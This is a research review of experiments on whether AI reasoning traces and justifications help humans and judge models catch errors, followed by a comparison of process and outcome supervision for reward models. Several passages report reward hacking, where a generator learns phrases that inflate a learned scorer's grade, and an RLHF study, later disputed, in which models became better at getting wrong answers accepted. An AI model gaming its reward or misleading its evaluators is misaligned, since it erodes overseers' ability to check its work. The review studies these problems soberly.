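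About two-thirds of this 24-point gain came from following right answers more often, and the other third from correcting wrong ones. Reading the explanations therefore improved results, partly by helping people catch errors. But each group had only 20 people, and those who saw only the answer did remarkably badly. They would have scored 60% by copying the model every time, so anything that made them follow it more could have helped them a lot. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw only the answer already beat the model. The texts also differed, and an explanation written for a reader may compare the answer options more clearly than a summary of a trace does. The larger experiment is better evidence about summaries, but the smaller one is a reason not to assume that every kind of written reasoning will fail in the same way.

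Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw either a verbal explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who read verbal explanations corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the model's probability for each option, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Verbal explanations may be more useful for verbal arguments than for visual patterns.

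### Knowledge that the model lacks

A person with less general knowledge than the model may still have important information the model lacks. For example, a manager has met the job applicant, and a doctor has examined the patient. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information when they can read the model's reasoning.

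The researchers asked 752 people to decide whether to hire applicants based on ratings. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model both had ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either other rating in the formula that determined the right decision. They were told that the model did not have this rating. In every round, people made their own decision first, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one line of argument and some saw three.

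| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

With the extra rating, people overruled the model more often, as they should have. But those who could see the model's reasoning overruled it less often than those who couldn't, and the rating improved their accuracy less. This overreliance is troubling because participants had the rating and knew that the model lacked it.

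The effect is modest, since people who saw extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit that others got from the extra rating. Part of the shortfall arose because the model used the shared information better than people did in the first 20 rounds, so following it slightly raised their accuracy and left them less to gain later. Chen and colleagues also wrote the hiring formula themselves, and an experienced manager might stick to a personal impression more firmly than a participant sticks to a number on a screen.

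### Why readers defer to the model

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for overreliance: the fluency of the text, the effort of checking it, and anchoring on what the reader sees first.

Readers may take a text's fluency, or how easy it is to read, as a sign that the reasoning is sound or that they have understood it. This account fits Palod and colleagues' finding that readers who found a trace helpful accepted nearly everything, and the effect of a confident closing sentence in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Fernandes and colleagues tested the idea statistically. Both kinds of reasoning made the chat seem more interesting and exciting, and people who rated it higher on these qualities overestimated their scores more. Once the analysis included these ratings, trust no longer predicted the overestimate. However, participants rated the chat after finishing the questions, so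 believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more, rather than the reverse.

The second explanation is that people check reasoning only when checking is easy enough to seem worthwhile. Two teams draw opposite predictions from a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Lim and colleagues expect people to verify more when verifying is easy, while Fernandes and colleagues take the paper to predict that a demanding explanation will reduce overreliance. The experiments favour Lim's reading. People found more errors, and found them faster, when the layout made the steps easier to trace. In the chat experiment, readers of full traces reported hardly any more workload than people who saw only answers, which suggests that many of them didn't work through the text. About 35% described using the model mainly as a source of answers, and only 21% said they formed their own answer first and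 then compared it with the model's. One participant found the responses "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would have taken too much time.

Effort can't explain everything, because Chen and colleagues found that brief and extensive reasoning raised agreement by about the same amount, although brief reasoning was easier to check. The mere presence of a plausible argument may have been enough to raise agreement. A 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues supports this possibility, since even explanations with no useful content affected people's trust in a system.

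Chen and colleagues rule out anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, as the cause of their result. Committing to an answer before seeing the model's should reduce anchoring, but everyone in the hiring experiment did this and visible reasoning still increased agreement. Hiding the model's answer behind a button didn't protect readers of full traces either, although a trace leads towards its answer and could itself act as an anchor.

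### Experts, time and follow-up questions

Most of these participants were not experts, had little time and could not question the model. People who favour showing the reasoning can reasonably object that a specialist with more time might use a trace very differently.

The objection is strongest against Palod and colleagues' experiment. They chose readers who couldn't solve the problems and planned about 20 minutes for the whole session, which included eight exam problems and several questionnaires. The result applies to people who need a quick verdict on a problem they can't solve. It is weak evidence about a chemist who can look up a constant or rework a doubtful step. Lack of expertise matters less in the experiments on planted errors, because most students can follow grade-school arithmetic, and in the hiring task, because participants had the decisive information. But the hiring task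 required 40 rounds of decisions for a few cents each, so participants had little reason to think hard about any one of them.

The complaint that participants couldn't ask questions doesn't apply to the chat experiment, where they could ask the model anything. Some asked it to explain or shorten its reasoning, but summaries still didn't raise participants' scores. The average time spent on the study ranged from 43 to 59 minutes across groups. However, participants were promised a bonus for estimating their score correctly rather than for solving more questions, so they may not have made full use of the chance to ask.

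The best evidence about experts comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without a model, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second figure has a wide uncertainty range, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

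Some of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group that saw the reasoning still did better. But among only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer significant.

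They conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures provide little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time after reading the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time after seeing the short version. Radiologists who instead saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification, adopted the first entry in 80.0% of such cases, so offering alternatives did not by itself make even experts more sceptical.

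## Seven models compared: does greater ability make errors easier to spot?

The radiologists all worked with GPT-4, and most of the other readers saw the output of a single model, so those experiments can't show what happens as models improve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same judges the work of seven models to test whether more accurate models make mistakes that are easier to catch. They concluded that they don't, and that judges are often worst at catching the mistakes of the most accurate models. Their figures support this fairly well for factual questions, but the evidence from mathematics is much weaker than it looks.

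The team used "justification" to mean the working or explanation that a user sees with the answer, so they left out any hidden chain of thought. The judges were three small, cheap models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The team took 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many academic subjects), the harder MMLU-Pro, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

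### Balanced verifiability

To allow for both the base rate and what a judge could have worked out alone, Zhu and colleagues collect two verdicts on each answer, one without the justification and one with it. They sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification was right. For each cell they work out *v*, the share of verdicts that are correct when the judge sees the justification. The balanced score is the plain average of the four shares:

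*v*(balanced) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with these results:

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Answers in the cell | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

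The score is (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.70. The judge was right about 87 of the 100 answers, but mostly because so many of them were correct and easy to accept. The balanced score gives the eight mistakes that the judge missed at first the same weight as those sixty correct answers.

A score of 1.0 means that judges who saw the justification were right every time. Guessing would produce 0.5, as would accepting every answer (0, 0, 1 and 1) or ignoring the justification and repeating the first verdicts (0, 1, 0 and 1). Because the cells are weighted equally, a cell with only two answers still makes up a quarter of the score, a drawback that becomes serious with very accurate models.

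### Comparing the judges with students

Zhu and colleagues checked their model judges against 19 university students, using the 40 competition problems mentioned earlier. To take part, students had to pass a test in which they judged six model-written solutions and located the errors. Each student then judged eight answers without the justification and eight with it. They had up to four minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

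| Share of correct verdicts | Answer only | Answer plus justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Model judges, answering directly | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Model judges, with a scratchpad | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The students gained nothing from the justifications, probably because they could check most of the answers themselves. Their small drop, about four verdicts out of roughly 150, is no evidence that the justifications did harm. The model judges had much more to gain when they had to answer directly.

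The team also measured agreement between a model judge and a student using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the judges saw only the answer, kappa was 0.065 if they gave a verdict immediately and 0.481 if they first reasoned in a scratchpad. When they also saw the justification, kappa for immediate verdicts was 0.501. For the main experiments, the team therefore let the judges use a scratchpad when they saw only the answer and asked for an immediate verdict when they also saw the justification.

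The paper calls this high agreement, but the value is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The study also covered only mathematics, so the results on factual questions depend on judges that the team did not compare with people.

### Further training of the same model

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training (here a method called direct preference optimization), it learns to favour the better-rated response in each pair. Zhu and colleagues followed two openly released models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through these stages to the final release. The table gives the judges' accuracy for Tulu on GSM8K.

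| Stage | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Mistakes missed at first | Mistakes caught at first | Right answers doubted at first | Right answers accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
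| Final release | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

Accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. The verifiability score rose by about 0.10 from the base model to the final release. It rose for both models on all four benchmarks in this experiment, by 0.05 to 0.13. Zhu and colleagues describe verifiability as stagnant, but that is true only after the first step.

The gain came almost entirely from right answers. Judges had doubted many of the base models' right answers even when shown the justification, and they doubted far fewer after the models were trained. Detection of wrong answers did not improve similarly. Averaged over the two cells of wrong answers, the change in detection ranged from a 9-point fall to a 3-point rise, depending on the model and benchmark.

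Preference training seems to have made detection worse. Before this stage, judges on GSM8K eventually caught 71.7% of the Tulu mistakes they had initially missed. After it, they caught 60.2%. The paper suggests that preference training made every response more fluent, removing cues that might have revealed a mistake. Another possible reason is that this stage, which eliminated almost half of Tulu's mistakes, removed the obvious ones first, leaving mistakes that were harder to catch regardless of how the model wrote.

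The other results make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. Average detection of mistakes fell at this stage for both models on all four benchmarks, by 2 to 8 points. On MMLU-Pro, OLMo2-7B's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, which means few mistakes can have disappeared, yet detection fell from 76.5% to 71.9%. Any one of these eight falls could be noise, but it is less likely that all of them are.

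A cleaner test would compare a model's answers before and after training, using only questions that it got wrong both times. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve. When people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long reading passage, their false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it, while the model hardly became more accurate.

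This result may not be reliable, though it would otherwise be strong evidence that training can make mistakes more convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

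### Across models

The main comparison covers three small open models and four that the paper calls frontier models, though one of those four, Qwen3-8B, is no larger than the small ones. The table shows results on two of the five benchmarks. "Mistakes caught" is the average of the two wrong-answer cells.

| Generator | MATH500 accuracy | Balanced score | Mistakes caught | MMLU accuracy | Balanced score | Mistakes caught |
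|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 32.9% | 0.765 | 81% | 56.3% | 0.654 | 66% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.5% | 0.764 | 71% | 62.4% | 0.629 | 49% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 48.8% | 0.782 | 74% | 62.8% | 0.648 | 58% |
| Grok-4 | 78.7% | 0.765 | 62% | 71.6% | 0.539 | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.3% | 0.833 | 80% | 77.1% | 0.590 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.0% | 0.516 | 9% | 71.2% | 0.639 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.567 | 15% | 83.3% | 0.563 | 16% |

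Zhu and colleagues find that the most accurate models tend to have the lowest scores on all five benchmarks. MATH500 fits this pattern poorly, since Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the best score of all. The two very low scores belong to models that were right at least 98% of the time. Such a model makes three or four mistakes in one pass through 200 questions, so half of its score depends on how the judges handled those few answers. If the answer key were wrong on one or two questions, a judge who correctly accepted the model's answer would count as fooled.

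MMLU gives better evidence, because even DeepSeek-V3 got about 33 questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3, Maverick and Grok-4 all scored lower on both MMLU and TruthfulQA than any of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications, judges accepted 72.5% of the MMLU mistakes they had rejected when they saw only its answers and could think in a scratchpad. They no longer had the scratchpad when they read the justifications, which may account for some of the change, but they lost it for OLMo2-7B too and accepted only 15.6% of the equivalent mistakes. Tu and colleagues found much the same when judges read the reasoning of the later DeepSeek-V3.1.

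Grok-4's figures are less reliable. Its MMLU accuracy of 71.6%, level with that of an 8-billion-parameter model, is surprisingly low for a leading 2025 model. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the grading program marked a response wrong whenever it couldn't find an answer letter in it. Some of Grok-4's "mistakes" may have been right answers in an unexpected format, and the judges may have been correct to accept them.

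The scores are also noisy. The paper gives three different GSM8K scores for the final Tulu3.1-8B (0.839, 0.788 and 0.757), perhaps because the answers came from different samples. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but the gaps in mistakes caught on MMLU are far too large to be noise.

The team also raised accuracy without changing the generator, by having it write five answers to each question and using a selection rule to pick one. When Tulu3.1-8B picked the answer it rated most likely to be true, its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 8.8 points and its balanced score by 0.006. The same rule raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy by 4 points but lowered its balanced score by 0.05. None of the nine selection rules consistently raised verifiability.

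### Harder mistakes or more convincing writing

A capable model gets the easy questions right, so the ones it gets wrong may be too hard for the judge as well. Its score would then drop even if its explanations were perfectly clear.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When they grouped problems by difficulty, judges were better at recognising right answers to easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. A separate model that checked the solutions also found fewer surface errors in those from stronger generators. Strong models' mistakes therefore seem to go undetected more because of the type of mistake than because of the difficulty of the question.

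This still leaves open whether strong models also write in a way that is harder to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this by having a model plant errors in other models' traces. The model inserted a wrong answer partway through a trace and carried it to the end with as few edits as possible. Because every generator's traces contained the same type of error, differences in detection should come mainly from the surrounding text. Small judge models also read natural errors, taken from problems that most generators had failed.

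The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of wrong traces that a judge flags with the share of flagged traces that are wrong. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Generator (accuracy over three benchmarks) | F1 on planted mathematical errors | F1 on natural mathematical errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (81%) | 0.832 | 0.470 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (70%) | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70%) | 0.901 | 0.846 |

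Judges did somewhat worse with GPT-OSS-120B's traces even when the errors were planted, so its writing may be part of the problem. The gap was much wider with natural errors, which suggests that the mistakes themselves matter more. But the two sets of problems differed in difficulty, and F1 also depends on how many traces were wrong, so this comparison only roughly separates the two causes.

Roytburg and colleagues also tried to measure how fully a trace spells out its steps. They took correct traces from 12 open models, cut them off at different points, and had two very small models continue from there. A trace that omits steps should help the small models less. Across the 12 models, accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with this measure, and GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh on it. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third, and only the two GPT-OSS models were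 more accurate than they were. The correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the models' overall ranks.

Trace length was much more strongly related to the measure (0.68). Kimi and DeepSeek-R1 wrote long, repetitive traces, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote concise ones. In mathematics, judges also did better with the generators whose traces had helped the small models most. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, presumably because the small judges didn't know the facts. A capable model can evidently write traces that weaker models can follow, but a reader may have to read a lot of text.

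The size of the judges also limits Zhu and colleagues' comparison. The judges stayed the same while the generators improved, so a falling score partly measures the widening gap in ability between the two. Better judges might have caught many of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes. The gap is still what matters to someone who can't get a better judge or become one.

### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues next tried to make mistakes easier to find by rewriting the three small models' justifications. Every method changed only the text around the original answer.

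Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not reliably help. Tulu3.1-8B rewrote them as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler and shorter prose. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the score for all three generators, by up to 0.08, and judges became 6 to 19 points worse at catching the mistakes they had missed at first. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Clearer layouts helped the people in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, but those layouts left the steps unchanged. A model that rewrites every sentence may remove the awkward passages that would have made a judge suspicious.

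Expressing doubt also did little. The team rewrote answers in uncertain language when the model had low confidence in them. They measured confidence in three ways: the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, the confidence it stated, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. For each measure, they ranked the answers and hedged the least confident 10%, 20% and so on, up to all of them. Low confidence often failed to identify the mistakes. If it had identified them, the score would have peaked somewhere in the middle, but it usually peaked at one of the extremes, most often when every answer was hedged, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

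Two methods that brought in new information worked better. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the justification with other answers to the same question, notes where they differ and which steps look doubtful, and rewrites the justification to show those doubts. This raised the score for all three generators on both mathematical benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. On GSM8K, the share of Tulu mistakes that judges caught after missing them at first rose from 42% to 61%.

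The method failed on factual questions. On TruthfulQA it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069, and judges caught fewer mistakes than before. Comparing a model's attempts can expose a calculation error because the model will often get the calculation right on another attempt. But if the model has learned a common misconception, its other answers will probably repeat it, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

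For factual questions, the team used oracle-rephrase. The rewriting model lists the claims in the justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewriting model then adds a visible note beside each doubtful claim. Scores rose for all three generators, by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, but the best MMLU score after rewriting was about 0.72.

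Both methods show that judges can use evidence of a mistake when someone supplies it, but they may not be worth the effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sees the question and the whole response, so its notes may only pass on a stronger model's opinion of the answer. A user with access to that model could ask it the question directly. A user could also put the extra answers needed for reflect-and-rephrase to a majority vote, which might correct the mistake instead of just exposing it. Training a generator to write checkable solutions, as in prover-verifier games, would avoid this repeated work.

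### Fewer mistakes or more visible ones

By design, the balanced score does not reflect how often a model is wrong, but that rate also matters to users. On MATH500, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 1.5 wrong answers per 100, so someone who accepted every answer unread would accept only those 1.5 mistakes. OLMo2-7B had a much better balanced score, but it gave 67 wrong answers per 100, and the judges accepted between 9% and 29% of those, which still leaves 6 to 19 mistakes.

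The choice is less clear on MMLU. The rates in the four cells give a range for what would happen to 100 answers from each model, but the exact numbers depend on how many answers fall in each cell.

| Of 100 MMLU answers | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 23–50 | 78–83 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7–23 | 12–16 |
| Answers rejected, right or wrong | 27–70 | 1–10 |

DeepSeek-V3 is far more useful than OLMo2-7B to someone who needs answers, because it provides many more right ones and may not leave any more undetected mistakes. OLMo2-7B could be the safer choice if a wrong answer did great harm and a rejected one did almost none, but only if the true figures lie near the favourable end of its range. The judges catch only one to five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 mistakes and may reject as many as six right answers, so a user could do about as well by skipping the check.

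## Grading each step of a mathematical solution

Zhu and colleagues asked their judges for one verdict on each answer. A single verdict doesn't show where the mistake is, and if it depends only on the final answer, a solution with bad reasoning can pass. Researchers have trained models to grade mathematical solutions one step at a time, either to choose the best of many finished solutions or to reward a model during training. Step grades worked well for choosing solutions, but most published work on training reasoning models now rewards only the final answer.

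### From labels to a chosen solution

A reward model is a language model that scores another model's work. Under outcome supervision it learns from labels on final answers, and under process supervision it learns from labels on individual steps. Suppose that a square garden has sides of 4 metres, that fencing costs £5 a metre, and that a model has to work out the cost of fencing the garden. It writes:

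1. The area is 4 × 4 = 16, so the garden needs 16 metres of fence.
2. 16 × £5 = £80.
3. The fence costs £80.

The answer is right, but only because a square with sides of 4 metres has the same number for its area and its perimeter. For a garden with sides of 6 metres, the same reasoning would give £180 instead of the correct £120.

For outcome supervision, a program compares the final answer, £80, with the answer key and labels the solution correct, so nobody has to read it. For process supervision, a person reads the working and looks for the first mistake. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to point to the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. They treated the steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman,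 Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, had annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and gave the reward model no labels after the first mistake.

| Step | Outcome label | Process label, Uesato and colleagues | Process label, Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Area used as length | Correct | Incorrect | Negative |
| 2. Multiplication | Correct | Incorrect | None |
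| 3. Final answer | Correct | Incorrect | None |

To learn from step labels, the reward model reads the problem and the solution so far. After each step it predicts a single token that stands for "correct" or "incorrect", and training adjusts its parameters to make the annotator's label more probable. It can then read a new solution and give each step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get a score for the whole solution:

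score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ

If the three steps above received 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95, multiplying them would give the solution a score of 0.09. A solution that properly added up the four sides might receive 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, for a score of 0.90. Multiplying penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.54. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but then a solution with five doubtful steps can score the same as a solution with one.

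For a new problem, the generator writes many solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The usual alternative is majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model. Suppose three more solutions include fencing for only one side of the garden and answer £20, with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A majority vote over all five gives £20, while choosing the highest score gives the sound solution. Uesato and colleagues combined the two methods by adding the scores for each answer (here 0.99 for £80 and 0.60 for £20) and taking the highest-scoring solution that reached the winning answer.

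### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K problems. One version learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt, then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Annotators then checked solutions with right answers for faulty steps.

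| What the generator learned from | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

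Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training on grades for each step, and it needed only a few tokens of labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers had faulty reasoning behind them. In one problem, a man changes his face mask six times a day, and the model has to work out how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

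The rates of faulty reasoning are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would have been 2.1% if only faults that both annotators saw had counted, and 22.8% if faults that either saw had counted. By the same measures, the 4.4% rate would have ranged from 0.6% to 8.3%.

When the generator imitated human solutions, the choice of reward model for selecting among its solutions made little difference. This was not a strong test of step labels, since the team had them for only 1,560 solutions and built the process reward model on top of the finished outcome reward model. The outcome reward model had also learned something about steps by itself, as its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working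 out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

The scores also helped the system decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions scored lowest, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The checking therefore helps users who can leave some questions unanswered or pass them to a person, even if nobody repairs the rejected solutions.

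### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison using the base version of GPT-4, competition problems from the MATH dataset, which are harder, and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mainly showed annotators solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because obvious mistakes would have taught the reward model little. They used the scores only to choose among the generator's solutions, not to train it.

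| Share of problems answered correctly | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| 234 problems from recent exams, 100 solutions each | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On the MATH problems, choosing solutions by step scores gave 391 right answers, compared with 362 for outcome scores and 348 for voting. The lead of step scores grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also held on recent exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and on a mathematics competition, so the process reward model had learned more than the quirks of one dataset.

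The reward models had trained on different solutions, so the differences in their results may not have come from the labels alone. The team therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. The models trained on step labels again did best. Training on labels for whole solutions worked better when those labels came from the large reward model than when they came from the answer key. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which are correct according to the answer key but can be marked down by a model that evaluates the steps.

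This success for process supervision doesn't contradict the earlier near-tie, because Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. But a program graded each chosen solution only by its final answer, so some of the 391 successes may contain faulty steps.

More capable generators have since made this particular use of step scores unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 95.9% of the same 500 problems with a single attempt at each, without a reward model to choose among solutions. This shows that developers could get far above 78.2% without paying anyone to label steps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had a newer and stronger base model.

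### Why developers went back to final answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program gave each a reward *r* for a right answer, plus one for correct formatting. The training then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

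Leaving formatting aside, suppose four of the 16 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right solutions more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. If the fence solution is among the right ones, its mistaken first step becomes more probable too. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can check the answer, but they don't identify the step that caused success or failure.

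This crude signal still raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek had tried step-level rewards early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, lists the reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to decide whether an intermediate one is correct. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model raises its score without getting better at the task, and the developers then have to retrain the scorer. DeepSeek avoided using learned scorers to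 grade final answers on reasoning tasks for similar reasons, so its objection is partly to learned scorers in general.

Reward hacking explains why a scorer can be good at choosing solutions and bad at guiding training. When Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions, the generator stayed the same, so a bad solution could win only by exploiting a weakness in the scorer by chance. In training, the generator changes with every update, so if an empty phrase raises the score, the generator will learn to write it. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using learned step scores as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the opportunity for gaming that developers had removed by checking final answers with a program.

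A program can sometimes check the steps as well. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched the calculations in the dataset's worked solutions, with a penalty for excessive length.

| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid traces, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
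| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 |

The process reward raised accuracy by ten points, perhaps because a small model so rarely reaches the right answer that it learns little from outcome rewards. But the paper's figures show that the model trained only on process rewards wrote fewer valid traces and strayed further from the reference length, although the abstract reports more valid steps and closer lengths. The model often repeated steps or contradicted itself, and the reward gave credit for a matching number even when the argument around it made no sense. The mixed reward did much better on validity, though a mixture with only 10% process reward reached 49.3% accuracy, below outcome reward alone. The study used one tiny model and 45 traces per condition, so its results are weak evidence about large reasoning models.

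Other recent methods try to get feedback on steps without step labels. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the generator's latest work, which should make it harder for the generator to keep exploiting the same weakness. Another method, RL Tango, trains the generator and a step checker together and rewards both based on outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checker to predict whether the final answer is right and finds that it also gets better at judging steps, much as the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues did.

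DeepSeek returned to grading the reasoning when it moved on to proofs, which a program can't judge by checking the final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one model to find problems in proofs and rewards the model writing the proofs for fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. The checker sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so the team added a second check on whether its criticisms were real.

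### Labels that measure something else

Many researchers label steps automatically instead of using human labels. They cut a solution off after a step and have a model finish it several times. If six of ten continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.6. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that human labels are expensive but don't fit the reward model to one generator's tendencies, as automatic labels can.

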